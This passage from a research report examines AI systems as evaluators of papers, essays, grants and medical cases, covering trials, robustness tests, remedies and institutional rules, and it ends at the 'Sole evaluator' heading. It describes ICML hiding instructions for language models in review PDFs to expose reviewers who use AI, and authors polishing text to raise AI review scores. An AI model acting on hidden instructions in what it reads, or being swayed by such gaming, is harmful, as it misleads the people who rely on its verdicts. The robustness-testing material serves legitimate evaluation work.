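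Other medical trials also show that a clinician working with an AI is not automatically more accurate than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

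Specialists can still be hard to mislead. In a trial of AI help for lung pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists went wrong by adopting an incorrect AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That rate is low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times, but 12 out of 120 is still far better than the dermatology physicians did when CORA was wrong. Pathologists examine the tissue themselves, so they don't depend on the AI for evidence.

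### Limited AI help for peer reviewers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that compared two policies for human reviewers. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper, study related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

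Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. The results were nearly identical.

| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

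Some papers in the permissive group had reviewers who were under the ban, which could have hidden a difference. But Kim and colleagues also randomised reviewers and compared the scores that those under each policy gave the same 940 papers. The averages differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

Many reviewers did not follow the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use it did not allow. They mentioned heavy workloads and uncertainty about the limits. The survey left out people the conference had caught breaking the ban, so the true rates may be higher. An institution that relies on human review can't assume its reviewers have formed their opinions without AI.

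The null result is reassuring about limited assistance, but it doesn't show that AI-written verdicts are safe, because both policies prohibited them. Some reviewers broke that rule, though probably too few to change the average scores noticeably. About 15% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. If this had raised their scores by 0.3 points, the average would have risen by 0.045 points (0.15 × 0.3), which is within the confidence interval.

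Averages can also hide changes in which papers do well. If AI help raised the scores of polished papers and lowered those of plain ones by the same amount, the average score would stay the same, and the acceptance rate would barely change because a conference has limited room. The spread of scores was similar under the two policies, which makes a large shift unlikely, but a small one would be hard to detect.

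Scores can change a great deal when models write the verdicts. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. These averages don't show who was right, but the difference is much larger than any in the ICML experiment.

The conference's area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, gave slightly higher ratings to reviews of papers under the permissive policy. About half of this difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues accounted for the reviews' length. They cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave better ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. So area chairs are sensitive to presentation too.

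### When the AI checks the human

At ICLR 2025, an AI commented on finished human reviews, reversing the usual roles. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system, which they describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not given the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms. For example, when one reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the system pointed to a table in the submission with results for one version. The reviewer then asked about a newer version instead.

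Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback prompted revisions to roughly one review in six. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They looked only at reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised reviews in the trial were also about 80 words longer on average, so length may explain some of that preference.

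The feedback did not significantly change reviewers' average scores or the acceptance rate (32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without). This is the desired result for a system that helps reviewers explain their opinions without replacing them. Polish also has less opportunity to sway such a system, because the system does not assess a paper's merit. Reviewers could ignore its comments, and most did.

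### A screening programme where the combination worked

The best example of people and AI working well together is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a specialised image system, not a language model, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

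| Outcome | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The radiologists' reading workload had also fallen by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The article presents the 12% fall in cancers between screenings as an established benefit, but that difference was not statistically significant. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have caught.

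This task was favourable in several ways. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and they looked at the scans themselves. Most cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would eventually be found, so the programme could learn how often they were wrong. A university that gives an essay the wrong mark usually doesn't find out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks like this one, where the AI points to something in an image.

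Success in mammogram screening is weak evidence that a similar arrangement would work for job applications or research papers. Applicants and authors can learn which style of text the AI rates highly and write that way. The AI can make mistakes on mammograms too, but patients can't tailor their scans to it.

### Who should judge first?

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first works faster but may anchor on it. If she records her own opinion first, the institution can see how often the AI changes it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial in which 70 physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose cases based on real patients.

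Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, though physicians did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI answered first. But the AI averaged 87% alone, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped them. The result is a poor guide to cases where the AI makes a systematic mistake, such as overrating confident prose.

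The physicians' answers also swayed the AI. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had received those answers, compared with 3% when it had not. A journal editor who tells a model her opinion of a paper before asking for a second one may get her own opinion back. She can avoid this by asking for the review in a new session that doesn't contain her opinion.

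A third option is for the person and the AI to judge separately, with another person deciding when they disagree. Suppose each of the three is wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent. Then

both wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

they disagree: 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

total errors: 4% + 0.2 × 32% = 10.4%

That is much better than the 18% in the earlier example, but a person has to read every case in full, and a second person has to read nearly a third of them. The advantage shrinks if the first person and the AI make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4%, they disagree in only 16%, and total errors rise to 15.2%. When a style impresses both of them, they agree, and the case doesn't go to the third judge.

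Breast screening provides some support for separate readings. In Danish data on 257,671 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that the first radiologist alone caught 63.7% of cancers. Two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, caught 73.9% without raising more false alarms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that added an AI to two radiologists who could not see its result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than the usual two readings.

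Many institutions want AI to save reading time, so they may prefer to send only the doubtful cases to people. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes such a system for applications to its innovation competitions. The AI estimates each application's chance of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", and staff decide the "To Review" cases. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every scan.

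Sorting by the AI's estimate is risky when applicants can influence that estimate. Polish could move a weak application from "To Review" to "Pass", while a strong but plainly written one could end up in "Fail". Staff would not have to decide either case. They could find out how often this happens by reading a random sample of the "Pass" and "Fail" groups without seeing the AI's verdicts.

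## Can AI evaluators be tested and made more resistant?

An institution can measure how much presentation sways its AI evaluator before relying on it, which mainly requires a few weeks of expert time. Making the evaluator more resistant is harder. Several remedies reduce other faults, such as harshness or random error, but leave polished work with most of its advantage.

### A robustness test, step by step

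A robustness test checks whether verdicts stay the same when only presentation changes. Suppose a foundation uses an AI evaluator to score grant applications out of 10 and funds those that reach 6. It could test the evaluator like this:

1. Draw 200 past applications at random. Fix the model version, the prompt and the scoring form for the whole test.
2. Have a language model rewrite each application twice, once in confident, polished prose and once in plain, cautious prose, with the same facts in both.
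3. Show each pair to experts who don't know the purpose of the rewrites, and replace any pair whose substance they think differs.
4. Have the AI evaluator score every version five times in separate sessions, then score the plain versions five more times.
5. Compare the averages, and subtract the variation that appears when the evaluator rereads the same text.
6. Report the average shift and the number of decisions that change at the cut-off.

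The prompt has to stay fixed because it also affects the scores. When Li, Dou and colleagues shuffled the order of the rubric, one small model's correlation with reference scores fell from 0.65 to 0.61 on one benchmark.

*Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model for this procedure. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected, in four ways: more confident, less confident, more like native English, and more like non-native English. Confidence had a strong and consistent effect on six AI reviewers. The effect of native-sounding English was much smaller and varied by model.

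Their experiment also shows why the third step needs people. Vasu and colleagues checked the content with automatic measures, and on one of these the low-confidence versions scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Yet those versions had about nine times as many hedging words (13.6 per thousand words, up from 1.5). A measure that barely changes in response to so much hedging might also miss a claim that had become weaker. The confident versions only cut hedges from 1.5 to 0.8 per thousand words, so much of the gap between the versions may be a penalty for heavy hedging.

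### The test with numbers

Suppose the polished applications score 0.3 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 200 applications. Repeated scores for the same text also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average shift is 0.5 / √200, or about 0.035, so the shift is clearly real.

Some of the spread in the differences is only noise from rereading. Each difference compares two averages of five readings, so

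variance of the real effects = 0.5² − 2 × 0.5² / 5 = 0.15

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.39. If the effects follow a normal curve, polish helps roughly four applications in five and hurts the rest.

Now suppose the plain applications have an average score of 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1 before any noise. The expected results at the cut-off are then roughly these:

| Comparison | Fail, then pass | Pass, then fail | Decisions changed |
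|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version, scored again | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Plain version, then polished version | 28 | 6 | 34 |

Polish changes 34 of the 200 decisions, or 17%, although the average shift is only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Rereading alone changes 18, so presentation accounts for about 16 of the 34. The direction of the changes is more telling, because rereading turns as many fails into passes as passes into fails, while polish raises the number of passes from 63 to 85. Most of the changes are close to the cut-off. Of the 37 applications that scored between 5.5 and 6 in their plain version, about 20 pass once polished.

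The test needs 3,000 readings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports an average cost of 5.8 cents per review across 23,652 AI reviews of research papers. At that price, the readings would cost about $174. Two experts who spend 15 minutes on each pair would need 100 hours between them.

A foundation that only wants the average shift can skip the repeated readings. When Li, Wang and colleagues compared one review per version with three, the gaps between opposite rewrites changed by only 0.025 points on average. But the foundation needs repeated readings to count changed decisions, because without them it can't tell the 16 from the 18.

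The foundation should also decide in advance how large a shift it will tolerate, because a large enough test will detect even a trivial shift. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) treats whether a shift is detectable and whether it is small enough to tolerate as separate questions. It tested 29 AI measures of peer review quality on 4,044 rewrites that kept the reviews' meaning. Detectable shifts were widespread, and comparatively few measures were stable enough for practical use.

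### How repeatable are the scores?

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties percent.

The models that marked university essays look much steadier than GPT-6 Sol partly because they faced an easier test, repeating a mark once rather than giving ten identical scores in a row. Even GPT-5.4, the least consistent of the three, repeated its mark 84% of the time. If a paper's ten scores split nine to one, 80% of the possible pairs still match, and if they split five to five, 44% do. So any two of GPT-6 Sol's reviews of the same paper would match roughly 76% to 91% of the time, assuming that papers with varying scores got only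 two different scores each. That is similar to GPT-5.4's 84%, although the essays were marked out of 100, which leaves more room for small differences.

Voss seems too harsh in treating even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper as a basic failure. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, and human committees disagree on nearly a quarter of decisions.

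A model's scores can also be highly repeatable because it gives nearly every paper the same score, which barely helps in choosing between papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty current models reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's 1-to-4 scale and gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Asking for a percentile helps somewhat. On 40 papers with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.51), while its percentiles had an AUC of 0.72.

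In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) similarly criticise exact-match agreement for making no allowance for chance. A better measure of repeatability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the works. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) found that this share was only 0.417 when GPT-4o-mini rated ICLR abstracts three times, so more than half of the variation in single ratings was noise.

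### RAND's stress test for AI judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software, published by the American research organisation RAND, that automates much of this testing. The software takes works with known scores and makes altered copies by adding blank lines or spaces, changing the wording, or lengthening or shortening the text. It also makes exact copies to measure random variation. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered copy before the AI judge scores it.

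Dev and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges scored school essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on AI replies from two safety benchmarks. HarmBench covers harmful content, and FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score.

| Change to the text | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
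|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Different wording | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter | 48% | not tested | 73% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout did more damage than wording. The essay results don't support this, because the judges did about as badly on exact copies. Layout may have mattered for HarmBench, where accuracy was lower with all three kinds of change than with exact copies. For FORTRESS, new wording and extra length did more harm than layout. These patterns are tentative, because each figure comes from four judges and only ten texts, and the models are now more than a year old.

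The safety results matter because AI companies use such judges to compare models. If a judge's verdict depends on wording, a company could mistake a change in how its model phrases refusals for a change in the model's safety.

The software also alters the substance, which is essential because an evaluator that gave every application a 6 would pass all six steps above. When Dev and colleagues rewrote the FORTRESS replies to reverse the correct verdict, the judges got only 50% right. In a fourth benchmark, the researchers planted violations in records of AI agents at work. Three judges gave the right verdict on 14 of 16 records, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so on only 11.

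### What each remedy acts on

An institution whose evaluator fails the test has several options, which address different causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Unclear standards | Almost nothing |
| Panel of several models | Random error and the quirks of one model | Extra readings |
| Separate scores per criterion | Halo effect | Longer forms, disputes over weights |
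| Statistical correction | Average reward for length or style | A new rewriting experiment for each model |
| One plain style for all | Cues in wording and layout | Loss of real differences in clarity |
| Checking claims against evidence | Plausible but unsupported claims | Access to data, expert time |
| Oral examination | Polish that hides a lack of understanding | Staff time for every candidate |

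Stricter instructions are the least promising approach. In the experiment with rewritten research papers, they lowered the scores but did not shrink the gaps between versions. Vasu and colleagues also tried different prompts, which did not change the direction or significance of any effect. Even the general level of the scores is hard to control through instructions. When Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 put 92% of the papers on the accepting side of the scale and Opus 5.5 put 12% there.

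### Panels find more errors but share their biases

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different companies on 1,404 conference submissions. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. For n equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

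equivalent number of independent reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between models, eight models are equivalent to 2.6 independent reviewers and a hundred to 3.3, so adding more models would help very little. Mueller tried six ways to make the panels more independent, including more varied models and instructions against conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

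Averaging a panel's scores also can't remove a bias that every model shares. Adding Claude Sonnet 5, which marked most rewritten papers down, would not remove the advantage of bold claims, because it too preferred bold versions to cautious ones. Models also differ greatly in severity. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the average rating of the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, so whether a paper passes a fixed cut-off depends on which models are on the panel.

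Panels are more useful for finding mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI systems detected. The systems had similar detection rates but caught different errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. Two systems that each catch 40% of the errors, with a correlation of 0.35, would together catch about 56%, compared with 64% if their detections were independent. An institution could use a panel to list possible problems and leave the scoring to people.

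### Separate scores and statistical corrections

Scoring each criterion separately is meant to stop good prose from raising the other scores. It improved models' evaluations in Wu and Aji's experiment, but wording still affected the soundness and contribution scores of research papers. Separate scoring also doesn't guarantee a consistent overall grade. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models graded AI-written research against detailed checklists four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual items, but it repeated its overall grade for only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for Astra. Opus's few inconsistencies fell more often on the items that decided the grade.

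One advantage is that the institution can choose how much weight each score gets. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analysed ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, in which reviewers scored presentation, soundness and contribution separately. Among reviewers who gave a paper the same soundness and contribution scores, those who scored its presentation higher also gave it a higher overall rating. The increase per presentation point was 37% to 41% of the increase per contribution point. A conference that considers this excessive could calculate the overall score from the separate scores and give presentation less weight. This would not correct soundness or contribution scores that polish had already raised.

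A statistical correction estimates how much the evaluator rewards a feature and subtracts it:

corrected score = score − b × (amount of the feature − average amount)

Estimating b is difficult. If researchers estimate it from ordinary essays, they will penalise good students, who tend to write longer essays because they have more to say. They need to estimate it from rewrites that keep the substance the same.

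They also need a measure of style that does not simply reflect strong results. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) offer one for abstracts in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*. For each paper, a language model writes 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from very cautious to visionary. A second model compares the real abstract with each new one and picks which of the two makes stronger claims. An abstract that beats most of the 30 is bold relative to its content. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 styles into two random halves, the halves ranked the papers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89.

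Even a good estimate of b leaves most of the problem unsolved, because polish affects some works more than others. In the example with 200 applications, the typical presentation effect is √(0.3² + 0.39²), or 0.49 points. Subtracting the average of 0.3 from every polished application leaves a typical effect of 0.39 points, only about a fifth less. Applicants who learned the formula could also switch to features it does not measure.

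Moving the threshold is an easier correction, but it only addresses scores that are too high or too low overall. Huang and Zhou found that GPT-4o-mini rated nearly every ICLR paper above the usual threshold, and that its decisions improved when they raised the threshold to match the real rejection rate. Raising the threshold doesn't change the order of the papers, so a polished paper that was ranked above a better one is still ranked above it.

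### One plain style for everyone

An institution could have a model rewrite every submission in the same plain style before evaluation. This is the most direct remedy because the evaluator never reads the original wording.

An experiment by Guo gives some support to using a plain-style filter on submissions. Newer versions of Claude Opus write harsher reviews than older ones, and Guo tested whether the cause was their tone or their criticisms. GPT-6.1 Sol rated papers from the reviews alone, with the scores removed. The share of papers it put on the accepting side was 35 percentage points lower when it read the newer version's reviews than when it read the older version's. After a rewrite that kept every technical point and dropped the evaluative wording, the gap was 24 points. The rewrite removed perhaps a third of the difference, though the margins of error overlap, and left the part that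 came from the criticisms themselves. A good plain-style filter should likewise reduce the effect of a submission's wording and keep the effect of its content.

Rewriting can also destroy information. Huang and Zhou gave GPT-4o-mini either the original abstracts or uniform 200- to 300-word summaries of the full papers. Its ratings correlated with human scores at 0.33 for the abstracts and 0.19 for the summaries. The summaries left out a great deal, so a full-length rewrite would probably do less damage. But it might still turn a muddled argument into a clear one and give the author credit for clarity that the model supplied. The model might also add or drop a claim, so the applicant would need a chance to check the version the institution judged.

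Scoring clarity on the original and merit on the plain version would preserve a legitimate reward for good writing. Applicants could still overstate their results, because a faithful rewrite of "works in general" would keep that claim. Evaluators can correct for overstatement only by comparing the claims with the evidence.

### Checking claims and questioning people

Models can check fairly well whether a text contains what someone says it contains. They are worse at noticing that the work itself is wrong, and the models Hamroun tested missed many of the flaws he had planted. Claim checking is therefore most promising where the checker can look up something definite, such as a reference, a qualification or the output of a program. It makes polish less valuable because a confident sentence gets no credit until someone finds support for it. Checking takes much more work when the evidence is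 a laboratory's raw data or an applicant's record with a former employer.

Another remedy is an oral examination, in which the person explains the work without a writing tool. A student who can't defend an essay's main argument probably did not understand it, however well the essay reads. None of these experiments tested oral examinations, so their effect on accuracy is uncertain. Interviewing 200 candidates for 15 minutes each would take one examiner 50 hours. Delivery can also sway examiners. Expressive lecturers get much better ratings without teaching much more, and a candidate who is nervous or speaking a second language could do worse than the work deserves. Examiners could limit this bias by asking everyone the same questions and scoring only the content of the answers.

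### Why a passed test expires

Companies replace their models within months, and a new version can behave very differently. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo found that the share of submissions rated on the accepting side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version, on 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60 submissions. Random variation can't explain this, because when Guo ran the same versions again on 24 papers, at most five switched between the accepting and rejecting sides.

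The order of the papers was more stable. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. A model update would therefore affect a conference that accepts the top 30% less than a university with a fixed pass mark. Guo did not measure sensitivity to presentation, but that can also change between versions, so an institution would need to repeat the robustness test for each new one. Repeating the test takes little work because the experts have already approved the rewritten pairs.

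Those pairs don't stay useful indefinitely, though, because older works and discussion of them may be in a model's training data. Given only the titles of papers that ICLR had already decided on, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27, all correctly. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, when about five acceptances would have been expected. A model that has memorised the decision on a paper may give both versions the same score and so appear resistant to polish. Unpublished applications are therefore safer test material than famous papers.

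Submitters' methods also change. Baumann and colleagues raised AI review scores just by asking a language model to rewrite papers, and submitters can do the same whenever a better writing tool or a new evaluator appears. A test built on last year's rewrites therefore doesn't show whether an evaluator can resist newer ones. To keep its tests current, the foundation could give its testers the newest tools, let them produce ten versions of each application, and have them submit the one that a model similar to the evaluator scores highest.

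## What roles do laws and institutions allow AI evaluators?

Most institutions let AI help a human evaluator but don't let it decide alone. Their rules otherwise vary widely, even within one field, and few mention presentation. Conferences and funders mainly want to protect confidential work and keep a named person responsible for each review. Lawmakers have mainly targeted discrimination and decisions that no person checks.

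The table orders the possible roles from the most restricted to the least.

| Role | What the AI does | How polish could affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Nothing | Only through human readers |
| Help with reading and wording | Explains the work to the evaluator or edits her text | Through summaries that repeat the author's framing |
| Error-checking | Points to possible mistakes for a person to verify | Slightly, if smooth text hides a mistake |
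| Triage | Sorts works for different treatment | By moving a work into a better pile |
| Parallel verdict | Judges alongside a person who also reads the work | By pulling the person towards the AI's opinion |
| Primary evaluator with appeal | Sets the result unless someone challenges it | Directly, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Sole evaluator | Sets the final result | Directly |

### No use

Research funders have some of the strictest rules. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and UK Research and Innovation adopted a similar ban for its assessors in 2024. Their main concern is confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into a public chatbot has disclosed someone's unpublished ideas. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a survey of policies for reviewers,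 finds the same motive in academic publishing and reports that medical journals prohibit AI more often than AI conferences do. A funder that ran a model on its own computers would remove the confidentiality problem, but the model would be just as easy to sway.

In a randomised experiment, ICML 2026 compared two policies for reviewers, one banning AI and the other allowing limited help from it. To enforce the ban, the organisers gave reviewers PDFs containing hidden instructions for language models to put telltale phrases in their reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, roughly 2% of submissions, belonging to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did.

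Baumann and colleagues call the policy impossible to enforce, which seems too strong given the 497 rejections. But the trap only catches reviewers who upload the file and copy the output without noticing the phrases. More than a fifth of reviewers under the ban later admitted to using a language model, so most of those who used one probably went undetected.

### Help with reading and wording

ICML's permissive policy belongs in this category, as do the rules of many journals. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, lets reviewers use AI to improve the language of a report or search the literature if they disclose it, but bars them from uploading any part of the manuscript. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) contrasts this with the policy of the *Journal of Finance*, another leading journal in the field, whose referees may have AI draft their reports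 if they check the facts and remain accountable.

Other institutions emphasise authorship. PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of papers that have not yet appeared in a journal, expects every review to have a human author. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains that the platform wants to make AI use visible without punishing it. Some reviewers had published several reviews in quick succession while properly declaring their AI use. In England and Wales, the judiciary's 2025 guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis.

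Summaries are less neutral than these rules imply. Dolan describes an analysis in which chatbots often stated research findings more broadly than human experts did, and newer models were among the worst. A reviewer who relies on such a summary may credit a paper with a wider result than its authors claimed. Nobody seems to have measured how often this changes a review, but broader framing did raise the scores AI reviewers gave.

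ICLR 2026 went further and allowed reviewers to use language models to write reviews, though reviewers are still responsible for the result. But a reviewer who accepts the model's assessment along with its draft has in effect made the model the evaluator.

### Error-checking

Even Baumann and colleagues, who oppose automated reviews, accept AI for tasks such as finding formatting errors and invented references, because a person can quickly check what it finds. They are more cautious about tools that look for mistakes in proofs or statistics, citing false positive rates as high as 35%.

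The burden on reviewers depends on what a 35% false-alarm rate measures. If 35% of the tool's warnings are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 warnings wastes time on 35. If the tool instead flags 35% of sound papers, the share of false warnings can be much higher. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a serious error and the tool catches 8 of them. It also flags about 32 of the 90 sound papers, so four in five of its warnings are false.

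AI seems well suited to suggesting possible problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns people had raised than a single human reviewer did, but most of this advantage disappeared after an adjustment for review length. This supports using AI to produce long lists for someone else to sort, but not treating a long list as a sign of good judgment.

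In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes a more radical division of work. Authors would submit a short brief for people to read and a full experimental record for machines to verify, for example by rerunning the analysis. A paper would have to pass both stages. Kostakos expects critics to object that people would reward fashionable pitches, and replies that an appealing brief with an unsound record would fail verification.

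The reply holds for unsound papers, but it doesn't help when two records are sound and one team writes a better brief, because the human judges would then have less detail to correct their first impression. The proposal would make the machine's part of the evaluation much harder to sway with prose, but it might make the human part easier to sway.

### Triage

Rising submissions are pushing conferences towards automatic sorting. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review. Baumann and colleagues complain that conferences rarely disclose such screening, which makes it hard for authors to object. Publishers are also building tools, including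 one that Google DeepMind and Springer Nature are developing to relieve the strain of rising submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

Polish has much less room to sway an AI that sorts submissions by verifiable problems than one that sorts them by predicted quality. *This is the Alignment journal development blog series* describes a new journal on AI alignment that plans to begin by giving an AI assessment to the editors who make the first check. The journal might later return submissions automatically, but only for significant and verifiable problems, and authors could bypass the decision. Polish would have little effect on such checks because good writing doesn't change whether, for example, a dataset is missing.

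OPRAISE includes triage in its "marking assistant" scenario, where AI would rank essays by quality or pick out those that are hard to mark. A university could not find the hard essays by having one model mark each essay twice, because the models nearly always repeat their own marks. Comparing marks from different models would save little work, because the three in the study disagreed about the band for too many essays.

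### A parallel verdict

The labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26 gave no score or recommendation, so they stopped just short of a parallel verdict. In a more cautious trial at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, authors saw the AI review only after they had finished replying to the human reviewers, and the AI had no part in the decision. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and area chairs judged the reviews without knowing how each had been produced. The alignment journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they submit their own, to avoid anchoring.

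OPRAISE's "quality assurance" scenario is a true parallel verdict. An AI marks every essay independently, and a large difference from the human mark triggers a review. This sounds safe, but the AI's habit of bunching marks towards the middle would cause trouble. From the average relationship between human and AI marks across the three universities,

human mark − AI mark ≈ 0.73 × human mark − 43.8

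If a difference of 8 marks between the human and AI marks triggers a review, the typical essay with a human mark above about 71 or below about 49 would qualify, even if its marker had made no mistake. Staff would spend their time defending Firsts and fails, and might start marking towards the middle to avoid reviews. A better trigger would compare the AI mark with the mark the AI usually gives essays with the same human mark.

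Even with that correction, the check would miss essays whose style impressed both markers.

### Primary evaluator with appeal

Some institutions already combine automated evaluation with human review. In 2023, Texas introduced automated scoring of written answers in its state school tests, using a specialised scoring program rather than a general-purpose chatbot. People rescore about a quarter of the answers, and families can request a human rescore for $50, which the state waives if the score rises. In 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator must review each decision it drafts before the decision takes effect, without either party having to appeal.

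OPRAISE considers AI acceptable as a primary marker only once its performance improves and if there is some human review, such as a person marking a sample. It also warns that a university's switch to AI marking could be hard to reverse. Once staff have moved to other work, the university may no longer have enough good human marks to notice that the AI has become worse.

Appeals are a weak defence against polish because applicants who benefit from it have no reason to appeal. In the earlier example of 200 grant applications, polishing turned 28 fails into passes and 6 passes into fails. Of these applicants, only the six who went from pass to fail have a complaint, and they would need to know that the wording was the reason. If the foundation has a fixed number of grants, it will also reject some plainly written applications to make room for the 28, and those applicants know even less about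 why they were rejected.

UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends giving authors a right to respond to AI reviews before a human reviewer makes the final judgment. This is more useful than a right to appeal an unexplained score because authors can point out false criticisms, but it won't reveal that a rival got too much credit.

### Sole evaluator

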